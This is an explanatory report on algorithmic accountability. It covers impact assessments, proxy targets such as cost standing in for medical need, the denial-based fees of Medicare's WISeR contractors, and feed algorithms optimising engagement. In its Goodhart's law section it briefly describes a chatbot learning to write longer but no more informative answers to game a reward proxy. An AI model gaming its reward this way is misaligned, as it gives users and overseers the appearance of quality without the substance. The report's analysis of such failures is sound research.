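# Reward signals, measured harms, halt authority and consultation in the governance of automated systems

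## The four questions and the impact assessments that ask them

Algorithmic accountability is the study of who must answer to whom for what automated systems do to people. These systems help decide which claimants receive a welfare payment, which families a child-protection officer visits and which posts appear in a news feed. Scholars and lawmakers in this field have borrowed the impact assessment from older kinds of regulation. An impact assessment is a documented study of a project's likely effects, carried out before the project goes ahead. An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) does the same for software, and ideally the assessors renew it while the software is in use.

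Four questions recur in this literature, though seldom together. What is the system rewarded for? Which harms does anyone measure? Who may stop it? Are the people it affects consulted before it does something irreversible?

In this report, an automated system is software that makes or materially shapes decisions or actions affecting people, whether it follows fixed rules or learns. Its objective is the quantity its builders set it to increase or decrease. A harm is a setback to the interests of a person or group, whether or not anyone records it. Halt authority is the recognised power to stop a system, as distinct from the practical ability to switch it off. Consultation means seeking the views of affected people while those views can still change the decision.

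### One city, four ways to go wrong

Suppose a city buys software to screen housing benefit claims. The software scores each claim for likely fraud, the city suspends payment on high-scoring claims, and a caseworker then reads the file.

The city counts every wrongful suspension and every eviction that follows from one. An ombudsman can shut the software off, and tenants' groups gave their views before the purchase. But the supplier tuned the scores to maximise the money withheld. Claimants who stay silent save the city the most money, so those least likely to answer a letter will tend to get high scores. The ombudsman has the power to stop this and the figures to justify it, but the pattern will return after every restart until somebody changes the objective.

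The software could instead have a sound objective, such as confirmed overpayments found per hour of casework, while the city miscounts the harm. The city logs a suspension as harmless if a caseworker later restores the payment, so it records a family that loses its flat during a six-week review as a claim paid in full. The ombudsman can still halt the software, but she sees no reason to because the log doesn't show the harm.

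Or the city might count evictions properly but leave it unclear who can stop the screening. Monthly evictions rise, but the benefits office believes only the council can suspend a contract, the council's lawyers say it is up to the supplier, and the supplier waits for written instructions from the benefits office, so the screening continues through the winter.

A city could also have a sound objective, an honest count of harms and a named official who can stop the software the same day, but never have consulted claimants. Any seasonal worker could have explained that her income varies in a way that looks like fraud in the payment records. Instead, the city learns this from its own figures in the first month. The official stops the screening at once, but by then people have lost tenancies that they will not get back.

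### Actors and forums

All four questions presuppose that someone has a duty to answer them. *Assembling Accountability*, a 2021 report from the New York research institute Data & Society, follows a 2007 article by Mark Bovens in defining accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A company that publishes a full account of its software to readers who have no power over the company is transparent but not yet accountable.

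The definition excludes much of what technology companies offer. A company's voluntary promise to audit its own products does not meet it, because the people who build and run the system also judge it. Data & Society still expects internal technical audits to supply most of the material in any future AIA. A hired consultant can see inside the system but answers to the client, so there is an actor but no forum unless a regulator has required the audit. An independent researcher's test of a face-recognition service from outside also falls short, because the researcher can judge the service publicly but the company does not have to respond.

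A company may not be bound by the recommendations of an impact assessment. In 2018, after the violence in Myanmar, Facebook hired a consulting firm, Business for Social Responsibility, to study the company's effects on human rights there. The consultants visited the country, interviewed roughly 60 stakeholders, and published recommendations, but no outside body could make Facebook adopt any of them.

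### From environmental law to computing

In environmental permitting, the actor proposing a project is separate from the forum that judges it, and the forum can refuse permission. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 brought impact assessment into US law. It required federal agencies to study how a proposed action would affect the human environment and to report the findings in an environmental impact statement.

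Data & Society describes a case from 2014, when Anadarko Petroleum wanted to drill dozens of coalbed methane wells across 1,840 acres of federal land in Wyoming. Because the land was federal, the plan required an assessment. Anadarko hired Big Horn Environmental Consultants, which recorded the condition of the soil, air and water, the vulnerable species and the historic remains on the site. The consultants graded each expected effect by severity and suggested ways to reduce it. They also compared the plan with a smaller one and with no drilling at all. Anadarko paid for the study, but the Bureau of Land Management decided whether to grant the permit. The bureau published the report, took comments from the public and then granted the permit.

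Computing scholars liked this model because a legislature could use it without understanding machine learning. Moss, Singh and colleagues point out in *Assembling Accountability, from the Ground Up* (2021), a short companion to the Data & Society report, that legislators in 1970 did not have to understand lead in soil or coal ash in the air. The legislators created a duty to assess, which gave environmental scientists a place in the decision and let the methods change with new science and new disputes. Privacy and data-protection law had already copied the model, and in 2017 the legal scholar Andrew Selbst proposed "algorithmic impact statements" for predictive policing.

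Environmental impact assessments have a mixed record, though. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, concede that impact statements have not solved environmental degradation, but credit them with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values and the public better informed. They also cite a failure in Corpus Christi, Texas, where the assessment for a highway did not anticipate that the road would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood. The residents later won a multi-million-dollar settlement from the Federal Highway Administration.

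Impact assessment is harder to apply to software than to highways. Assessors can study a road's plans before construction begins, but Moss and colleagues observe that many algorithmic harms emerge only once a system is in use, or become visible only in the aggregate. An assessment that ends at launch will miss these harms, however careful it is.

### The AI Now proposal

Reisman and colleagues, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, proposed a five-step version of the environmental process for public agencies that acquire automated systems.

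The agency begins with a pre-acquisition review, while residents and elected officials can still negotiate the terms or reject the system. The review has to cover systems acquired as gifts or through grants as well as those the agency buys. Palantir, a data-analysis company, gave its platform to the New Orleans police free of charge, which made it less visible to the city council. The mayor's office let the contract lapse in 2018, after a journalist exposed the arrangement.

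Disclosure comes next, in four steps. First, the agency publishes its own definition of an "automated decision system". Much of the dispute would be over this definition. One that is too broad would require the agency to assess a word processor's spell-checker, while one that covers only the profiling of individuals would miss police software that predicts crime by location. The definition must also cover the people who enter the system's data and act on its output, since a judge's reading of a risk score matters as much as how the score is calculated. Second, the agency describes each system, including its purpose, reach, internal rules for use and timetable. Third, it assesses each system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities. Fourth, it explains how it will deal with any problems it finds.

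The fourth part is a plan to let outside researchers examine the system after deployment, for instance within six months. Explanations of individual decisions cannot replace this access. More than 80% of the people stopped under New York City's stop-and-frisk policy were Black or Latino men, and an account of any single stop would not have revealed that pattern. Vendors may resist by claiming trade secrets. Reisman and colleagues answer that the existence of a system, the purpose of the purchase and the results of the agency's assessment are unlikely to be commercial secrets, and that contracts should require vendors to waive trade secrecy for testing and validation.

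During the comment period that follows, the public can question the disclosures and offer evidence that the agency overlooked. The agency may take comments on everything at once or part by part, and settling the definition and the list of systems before the rest has some advantage.

The due-process challenge is the enforcement step. Members of the public can go to an oversight body or to court if the agency has hidden a system, accepted a sweeping claim of secrecy or assessed itself badly, and will not correct the problem after the comments. Reisman and colleagues want this challenge to be strong enough to stop an agency from using a system that fails to benefit the communities it affects.

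Finally, the agency renews the assessment on a schedule, perhaps every two years, and again takes comments and allows challenges. If little has changed, a brief update is enough.

In Bovens's terms, the agency is the actor, and it defines the category, writes the assessment and runs the comment period. An outside forum with power appears only at the challenge. Accountability therefore depends mostly on that step, which requires someone with the time and money to bring a case. Reisman and colleagues warn that the research plan could similarly become an unfunded tax on researchers and communities. They suggest public money for auditors, or an independent body like an inspector general. Two years is also a long interval for a system that suspends payments every day. The proposal covers only public agencies, so it excludes a company that screens tenants or job applicants for its own purposes.

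### Ten components and two gaps

Data & Society compared five established kinds of impact assessment (fiscal, environmental, human rights, data protection and privacy) and found ten components common to them all. It also listed several ways each component can fail, and the table gives one for each.

| Component | What it settles | One way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of legitimacy | The law or accepted norm that gives the assessment force | The law is too vague to bind anyone |
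| Actors and forum | Who must answer to whom | One organisation plays both parts |
| Catalyzing event | What sets off an assessment | Exemptions let developers avoid it |
| Time frame | Whether it comes before or after launch, and how often | It comes before anyone has settled the design |
| Public access | Who may read the findings and evidence | Technical language shuts out lay readers |
| Public consultation | Whose views the assessment takes in | The hearing takes place and changes nothing |
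| Method | How assessors investigate | Developers fill in a checklist and never look at effects in the world |
| Assessors | Who does the work | They need the goodwill of the industry they assess |
| Impacts | What they measure, and against what alternative | The common metric leaves some harms out |
| Harms and redress | How injured people obtain a remedy | People with an unforeseen harm have nowhere to report it |

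Data & Society recommends no single arrangement of the ten components because each field has to work out its own with the people concerned. One component covers consultation. Two cover harm, because an impact is only what an assessment has agreed to measure and may differ from the harm itself. None covers the system's objective or the power to stop the system.

Both appear in the text. The objective appears most clearly in what Data & Society calls the specification dilemma. A system can hurt people by failing to work as specified, as when a false face recognition match puts an innocent man in jail, but also by working exactly as specified, as when an accurate match frightens people away from a protest. Data & Society later notes that internal audits measure a product against its own criteria for success.

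A Data & Society sidebar goes further, discussing software that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to score calls about suspected child abuse. The software predicts whether the child will face a major investigation or enter foster care within a year. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks objects that such a score measures how officials and courts have treated similar families in the past, and is at best a proxy for danger to the child. This is a strong argument about the software's objective, but Data & Society presents it as a problem of reconciling different methods of assessment.

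The report discusses stopping a project under two of its ten headings. Under "Actors and forum", it notes that a permitting agency may delay or reject an application, and it warns of a "toothless forum" that cannot compel change. Under "Harms and redress", Data & Society describes the Dakota Access oil pipeline as halted amid court findings that its environmental assessment was inadequate. But one of the two news stories it cites has a headline ending "Dakota Access Operator Ignores Court", which leaves some doubt about who could stop the oil. For government software, the nearest equivalent in the report is the hope that advocates will sue or press an agency to cancel a purchase.

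The AI Now proposal comes closer on both points but falls short on each. It requires an agency to disclose a system's purpose, but the invented city could truthfully give "detecting fraud" as its software's purpose whether the supplier tuned it to find overpayments or to withhold money. A successful challenge can keep a system out of use, but the proposal names no official who could switch one off between renewals.

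Much of this probably comes from the assessments' origins in projects such as gas wells. A gas well has no objective of its own to get wrong, and if the agency refuses the permit there is nothing to switch off, so assessors had little need for a heading on either the objective or the power to stop. Assessments of software that learns from feedback and changes after launch need both headings. An assessor can still raise the objective under "Method" and the power to stop under "Actors and forum", but she would have to think of it herself. She could complete all ten rows for the city's benefit software without recording what the supplier had tuned it to maximise or who was allowed to turn it off.

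## Choosing what a system is rewarded for

An assessor who asked what the supplier had tuned the city's benefit software to maximise might get more than one true answer. The engineers would describe the data they fitted the model to, and the sales team would describe the supplier's fee. People call both a reward, along with the feedback that some systems learn from while they run. It matters which one is at fault because different people have the power to change each.

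### Feedback, targets and fees

In the strict sense, a reward signal is a number that a learning system receives after it acts. The system adjusts so that actions followed by high numbers become more common. In the usual mathematical form, its goal is to maximise the expected total reward, E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], where r_t is the reward at step t. A news feed that learns from clicks works roughly like this, receiving a one for each click and a zero for each post the reader ignores.

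Most software that scores people is instead fitted to past records. Its builders take a file of past cases, choose one column as the target, and fit a model that predicts this column from the others. Fitting means finding the model whose predictions differ least, on average, from the recorded values. Once in use, the model gets no further feedback unless somebody refits it. If the target column records whether officials stopped a payment, the model will pick out people who resemble those whose payments officials stopped, for good reasons or bad. The Allegheny County child-protection score likewise predicts what officials will do about a family.

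An operator incentive is what the organisation running or supplying the system gains from its outputs, and it need not appear in the code. Suppose the supplier fits the city's model to a reasonable target, confirmed overpayments, but the city pays the supplier a tenth of all money withheld. The supplier then earns more by lowering the score at which payments stop, though the model predicts overpayments just as well as before, and it has little reason to fix a bug that stops too many payments. A government can have a similar incentive without a supplier, as Australia's did when it counted on budget savings from the automated welfare debts of the Robodebt scheme.

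Engineers can change a reward signal or refit a model to predict a different column of the data, but only the people who write the contract can change the fee. An auditor could read all the code without finding the fee.

### From an aim to a column of data

Organisations usually start with an aim, such as lending to creditworthy people, and somebody has to turn it into a target, a quantity that a computer can predict. Data scientists call this problem formulation. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), a research agenda on fairness at each stage of building a model, divides it into choosing what to predict, which inputs to use, and which cases the model will cover. A lender has no direct record of creditworthiness, so it might predict the probability that a borrower misses a payment. This is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the outcome that matters. Missed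 payments are an imperfect measure of creditworthiness, because a borrower might pay on time only by skipping meals, or miss a payment because the bank lost a transfer.

In *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), Samir Passi and Solon Barocas studied how a company makes these choices, drawing on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. They describe formulation as uncertain and difficult work involving many people, and they found that the choices are rarely self-evident. Ethical assessments often take those choices for granted and examine the finished model. Passi and Barocas argue that this misses much of the problem, because a project's fairness often depends as much on the formulation as on any property of the model. They also observe that some formulations prevail over alternatives that seem ethically preferable, and they look for the reasons in the team's everyday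 work. A study of one team can't establish how often this happens, but it does show that a target results from earlier decisions.

The city could use at least three measures for the goal "reduce fraud". Suspended payments are plentiful and recent, so a team with a deadline will be tempted to use them, but they show whom caseworkers suspected. Confirmed overpayments are better evidence, though they include honest mistakes, perhaps including the benefit office's own. Convictions come closest to the meaning of fraud, but they are rare, arrive years late, and depend on whom prosecutors chose to pursue.

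### Cost as a stand-in for need

The best-known case of a badly chosen target comes from American health care. Many US health systems use software to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give extra help to people with complex needs. The developers of one widely used product had it predict each patient's future health care costs. Sicker people usually cost more to treat, and billing departments already record those costs.

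Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, obtained the product's scores for patients at a large academic hospital, along with the patients' medical records. From the records, they could compare how ill patients were, which the software did not predict. Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. The software did not use race as an input, and it predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who checked how accurately it predicted cost would have found little wrong.

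The fault arose because the cost of a patient's past care can differ from how much care the patient needs. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* attributes Black patients' lower past use of care largely to the barriers they faced in getting it. Someone who can't get an appointment generates no bill, and the software scored the lack of a bill as a sign of health.

Obermeyer and colleagues then estimated how much the scores had distorted the programme. The hospital automatically flagged patients above the 97th percentile of risk. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above that line with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of flagged patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also reports these figures.

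A separate relabelling experiment had a smaller effect. The researchers fitted new models to the same patients and inputs, changing only the target. One model predicted total cost, another avoidable cost such as emergency visits, and another the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under total cost, 21.0% under avoidable cost and 26.7% under chronic conditions. Switching the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled their share. As expected, it remained below the simulation's 46.5%, because the simulation sorted patients by their recorded illness, which a model can only predict.

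The researchers then worked with the product's manufacturer on a target that combined health with cost, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes the corrected algorithm as much fairer and more accurate. It also repeats the researchers' caution that they had studied one algorithm at one medical centre, so other hospitals may have a larger gap or none.

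Auditors now have a name for this fault, label bias. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* defines it as the use of a biased proxy in place of the ideal prediction target (the "label" is the target column). Its example is using cost as a proxy for need. The checklist requires a reviewer to ask whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

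### How Medicare pays its WISeR contractors

A hospital can replace a bad target by refitting a model, but operator incentives are harder to change. Since January 2026, the United States has been running a large experiment with one such incentive in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Traditional Medicare seldom required prior authorisation, meaning an insurer's approval before treatment. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, has introduced it for selected services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. These services include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. The test will run until the end of 2031.

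In each state, one private technology company uses AI to help review the requests. A doctor can treat the patient without submitting a request, but the company then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out what a company earns for a refused request:

payment = B × (1 − d) × 0.25 × q

B is the regional benchmark, normally the average amount Medicare spent on a visit involving that service in the state over the previous twelve months, excluding the patient's share. The discount d is the proportion of claims for the service in the state that Medicare's ordinary contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. CMS subtracts it because Medicare would have saved that money anyway. The quality multiplier q is 1 for a company that earns at least 85% of the available quality points, 0.95 for one that earns 60 to 84%, and 0.9 for anything lower.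 When the company rejects a bill after treatment, CMS replaces B with the amount Medicare would have paid.

Suppose a service has a benchmark of $2,000 and a discount of 10%. A company with a good quality score earns $2,000 × 0.9 × 0.25 = $450 for refusing it, a company in the lowest quality band earns $405, and neither earns anything for approving it. Medicare pays its ordinary contractors for the cost of their reviews whether they approve or refuse, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, noted in a decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026).

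In comments that GAO quotes, the American Medical Association, a doctors' organisation, had warned CMS that companies paid by the volume of denied services might refuse necessary care "in pursuit of savings".

CMS says it designed the payments to discourage wrongful refusals, and its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists the safeguards. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The company gets at most one payment per patient for a given service and bears the cost of every resubmission, so a careless refusal can cost it money. It loses the payment if it reverses itself on a resubmission made within 120 days, or if the patient or doctor wins an appeal. CMS also audits the companies' decisions and can withhold their pay or expel them. Doctors who submit ten requests and have a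 90% approval rate earn an exemption from review for at least a year.

These constraints matter, but several depend on somebody contesting the refusal. The company earns nothing for a wrongful refusal if a doctor contests it and wins, but if the patient gives up, it earns as much as it would for a correct one, unless CMS finds the error itself. From the guide's wording, the company also seems to keep its payment when a doctor waits more than 120 days, tries again and succeeds, because CMS treats the later attempt as a new request. The invented city had the same problem with claimants who did not answer letters.

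The quality multiplier is a weak counterweight. It can cut the fee by at most a tenth, so a company that fell from the top band to the bottom would recover its income with about 11% more payable refusals (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11). Withholding pay or expelling the company would hurt it far more, but CMS has to decide to do either.

The savings in the formula are also partly assumed. CMS acknowledges in a footnote that nobody knows what a doctor would have billed for a treatment that never happened, and the formula does not deduct the cost of any care the patient gets instead. WISeR therefore also relies on a proxy, since it counts a refusal that stands as waste avoided.

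None of this shows what the companies fitted their software to. Cohere Health, the Texas contractor, says it uses its technology only to automate approvals and never to deny care, according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, a critical account from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a publication that campaigns against insurers' practices. Even if this is true, the fee could still matter, because the company also decides how its clinicians handle requests the software does not approve. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* complain that the tools are proprietary and that busy clinicians tend to defer to them.

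### WISeR's first results

Doctors in the six states have provided less of the care under review. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the change in those states with the change in the rest of the country, using two years of records from before the launch and six months from after it. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that visits for epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the baseline and visits for the other reviewed services fell by 19.5%. TechTarget reports that the researchers saw no significant change in services outside the review, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the drop.

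They could not determine whether patients had lost wasteful or necessary care, which Neprash called the key open question. The payments don't distinguish between the two either. The fall in visits would be the same whether a company stopped only useless injections or only useful ones, and the company could earn the same fees if nobody challenged the refusals.

CMS had reason to want some kind of review. The health department's inspector general warned that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes had grown by nearly 700% in two years, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre that runs the programme, told reporters that the model "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care".

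But refusing requests may do little to reduce spending on skin substitutes, the largest item. They made up 83% of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent on WISeR services in 2024, according to an analysis by the health policy organisation KFF, reported in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* attributes most of the growth to rising prices, which prior authorisation does not directly affect. CMS changed its pricing rules for skin substitutes nationwide at the same time, so any fall in that spending should not be credited entirely to the companies.

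Delay is much better documented than wrongful refusal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records and has published about 1,800 pages. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters in those records in which CMS confronted four of the six companies within three months of the launch. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters. CMS told the Washington company that its pattern of denials raised questions, and threatened to withhold payment from the Ohio company, whose online portal had missed an extended deadline. The New Jersey company took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. The Arizona company blamed technical problems and a compressed start,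 and said clinical review had not suffered.

Cohen (2026), writing for EFF in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, concludes that the programme has caused widespread delays and denials and led to reports of patient harm. Hanson is more cautious and points out that the letters do not establish that anyone lost medically necessary care. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that had once been completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved. An Oklahoma rancher told KFF Health News, whose report CBS News carried, that he had spent ten hours on the road to get one injection that used to require a single trip.

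The approval rates look low, but they don't show why requests were refused. Federal and company officials estimated that 62% of Texas requests were approved at the first attempt, and one contractor in Washington approved only 47% through 30 March, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI*. A company might refuse half of all requests because half are wasteful, because doctors haven't learned the new paperwork, or because it is paid to refuse them. Independent clinicians would have to review a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed, to tell these explanations apart. CMS says it audits decisions, so it may already have some of the evidence.

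### Is the target a policy choice?

Data scientists usually choose targets, and procurement officials usually negotiate fees. Both are arguably making policy, as a legislature does when it sets the eligibility rules for a benefit. Most public aims have more than one defensible target, and no technical fact determines which to use. Because the choice affects who receives help and who bears hardship, whoever makes it should have to justify it as a policy.

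Obermeyer and colleagues pointed out that cost was a bad measure of need, but rejecting cost does not settle what should replace it. A data scientist could argue that the developers simply had to correct a mistake, and that this required no policy debate. The definition of label bias supports her, because it assumes that an ideal target exists. But several targets are defensible. Using a count of chronic conditions would prioritise the patients who are most ill, while using avoidable emergency visits would prioritise those whom better care might keep out of hospital. A hospital could also target the patients whom the programme would help most, which would rank some very sick people low because the programme could not improve their condition. Each of these is a reasonable meaning of need. Even cost is defensible if the hospital's aim is to control spending and it says so.

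The choice of target can change which people a system selects. In the relabelling experiment, the Black share of the highest-risk group ranged from 14.1% to 26.7% on the same data, depending on the target. Sick patients tend to have more conditions, more emergency visits and higher bills, so in some settings any sensible target will pick out mostly the same people. But two targets can give the same results for most patients and different results for those near the cut-off, where the decisions are made, and the differences can mainly affect one group. Anyone can check for this by fitting a model to each candidate target and comparing the two lists of people. If the lists match, the developers can use whichever target is easiest to measure for that system.

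The claim that no technical fact selects a target is the hardest to defend, because evidence plainly rules out some targets. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* describes tests of predictive validity, in which researchers check whether a proposed target predicts other outcomes related to the aim. A hospital could go further and run a trial of each target to see which one leads to better health. Developers should do more of this testing. Still, someone has to choose the related outcomes before testing and decide whether better health means fewer deaths, less pain or a narrower gap between groups. If one target prevents more deaths and another relieves more pain, a trial can measure the difference accurately but can't determine which target to choose. The claim holds only for the targets that survive testing, and in some projects only one target will.

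One objection to the conclusion is that almost every engineering decision affects somebody, and a legislature can't vote on columns in a database. On this view, the published rules set the policy, and the target or the fee only implements it. The health department made a similar argument about WISeR when it told GAO that the notice announcing the programme was mere guidance and that the model changed no eligibility, coverage or payment requirements.

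GAO rejected this in May 2026. The ordinary contractors must follow the companies' decisions, so the notice had in effect given authority over these claims to new decision-makers, who use new technology and earn money by reducing payments. GAO found that these changes could affect which claims succeed even though the coverage criteria stayed the same, and that the department should therefore have sent the notice to Congress before it took effect. GAO was applying a statute about federal rules, and it said the programme's actual effects were still unclear, but its reasoning is a good answer to the objection. Experts can keep choosing targets and drafting fees, as they draft most regulations, if they record the alternatives they rejected and somebody with public authority approves the result.

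The Senate did not vote on whether to take up a resolution to repeal the WISeR programme until July 2026, when the companies had been refusing requests for about six months. The motion failed 46–50. A House committee had approved a spending bill in June that would have cut off the programme's money, but the bill stalled. Congress instead passed a stopgap law, which leaves WISeR running and expires on 11 December.

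## Rewards learned from clicks and ratings

A system that learns from feedback differs from a model fitted once to past records because it keeps changing and its actions affect the people and data that determine its later rewards.

### How a feed shapes its own data

Suppose a news feed has one slot and two candidate posts, a recipe and a political insult. It estimates from past clicks how likely the reader is to click on each, and shows her the insult. She clicks, and its estimate for insults goes up. Its estimate for recipes doesn't change, because she never saw the recipe. The next day it shows her more insults. By then she has followed the account that posted the first one, and the person who runs the account has noticed the traffic and written another. After a few months the records accurately describe a reader who likes insults, partly because of what the feed chose to show her.

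Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three kinds of feedback in such a system. Control feedback is the system's reaction to what it observes under a fixed rule, and even a fixed predictor has it. Behaviour feedback changes the rule itself in response to results, as when a click raises the estimate for insults. Exogenous feedback occurs outside what the designers specified. For example, navigation apps sent so many drivers down a short cut through Los Gatos, California, that they jammed the town's roads.

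A fixed predictor gains behaviour feedback once someone refits it on data from its own use. For example, police software that sends patrols to places with many recorded arrests will lead to more recorded arrests there, and the next version will learn from them.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that found signs of such a loop on X, formerly Twitter. The researchers randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in summer 2023, and 4,965 people finished the study. The algorithm favoured posts with many likes and comments. It also showed more conservative posts and fewer from news outlets. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events, and 11.7% of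 them followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off for its existing users had no comparable effect.

The researchers' explanation is that people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm, so they still see those accounts' posts after it is turned off. They acknowledge that people who had chosen the chronological feed may instead have differed from the rest in ways the survey did not measure.

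A recommender can also learn from how users respond to a temporary intervention. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with a platform's campaign to promote social good. The campaign temporarily changed users' behaviour. The recommender learned from that behaviour and rearranged their feeds, and users remained more engaged after the campaign ended.

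### Goodhart's law

Clicks are a proxy for what readers want, and a system can optimize for them so strongly that they no longer track what readers want. This is Goodhart's law, named after a 1975 remark on monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with rewording the remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it. The usual version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

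A hypothetical feed shows a reader 100 posts a day. She clicks on 5% of the dull posts, 20% of the interesting ones and 40% of the inflammatory ones. Afterwards she regrets her clicks on the inflammatory posts and is glad of all the others.

| | Dull posts | Interesting posts | Inflammatory posts | Clicks | Glad clicks minus regretted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 80 | 20 | 0 | 8 | +8 |
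| Month 1 | 20 | 70 | 10 | 19 | +11 |
| Month 6 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 34 | −22 |

During the first month both figures rise, because the feed is mostly replacing dull posts with interesting ones. An engineer who checked then would conclude that clicks were a good target. By the sixth month the reader clicks far more often and regrets most of those clicks.

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways a proxy can fail, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises them. In the regressional case, the proxy tracks the goal imperfectly, so picking the highest scores also picks the largest errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. In the extremal case, the proxy works within the usual range but fails outside it, as the reader's clicks did after the first month.

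In the causal case, the proxy and the goal merely share a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a chatbot might learn to write longer answers that are no more informative. In the adversarial case, somebody games the proxy on purpose, as a writer does by promising something in a headline that the article doesn't contain.

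*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often the measure differs greatly from the goal. If large errors almost never happen, the top-scoring items mostly serve the goal well. If they happen often enough, the top of the list fills with items whose scores are nearly all error. This matters for a feed because it shows the reader only a handful of top-scoring posts out of thousands.

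### Experiments on engagement ranking

The table's numbers are invented, so they can't show whether real readers are happy with what they click on. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied this question in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Each user then rated all the tweets in random order. The study didn't assign people to use one feed or the other over time, so it can compare what the rankings select and how people immediately react, but not the effects of months of exposure.

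The engagement ranking picked tweets that were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary, and researchers often call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Readers also felt angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations overall and 0.37 for political tweets. They felt a little happier too, which fits the idea that the ranking selects for strong feeling of any kind. The political tweets it picked made readers think worse of the other side.

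The researchers also asked whether people wanted to see tweets like these. Overall, users slightly preferred the ranking's selection, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection, by 0.18 standard deviations. Engagement was therefore a tolerable proxy for what users wanted to see in most cases, but a poor one for political tweets.

Milli and colleagues simulated one remedy, which is to rank by what people say they want. They reordered each person's twenty or so tweets according to the person's answers, and the result was less angry and less partisan, mainly because the new ranking removed tweets from the reader's political opponents and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Tweets hostile to the opponents stayed about as common as before. Stated preference is also a proxy, and someone who cares about public debate might not want to maximise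 it. However, the simulation had very few tweets to choose from, and half of them had come from the engagement ranking.

Later experiments changed people's actual feeds. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 X users for a week. Pushing down posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes made people about 2 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale. Adding such posts made them about 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes.

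Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran the largest test, which covered 9,386 people, five alternative rankings and three platforms over six months around the 2024 US election. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by 1.5 degrees. People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X, which suggests that X's own ranking did not maximise time spent.

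These effects are small, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mostly because of two rankings, one that inserted news and one that showed posts contradicting political stereotypes. Another ranking, which promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, reduced polarisation without significantly worsening participants' experiences. The polarisation result only just passes the usual statistical threshold and was one of ten main outcomes, so it would be weak evidence alone, but it is close to what Piccardi and colleagues found.

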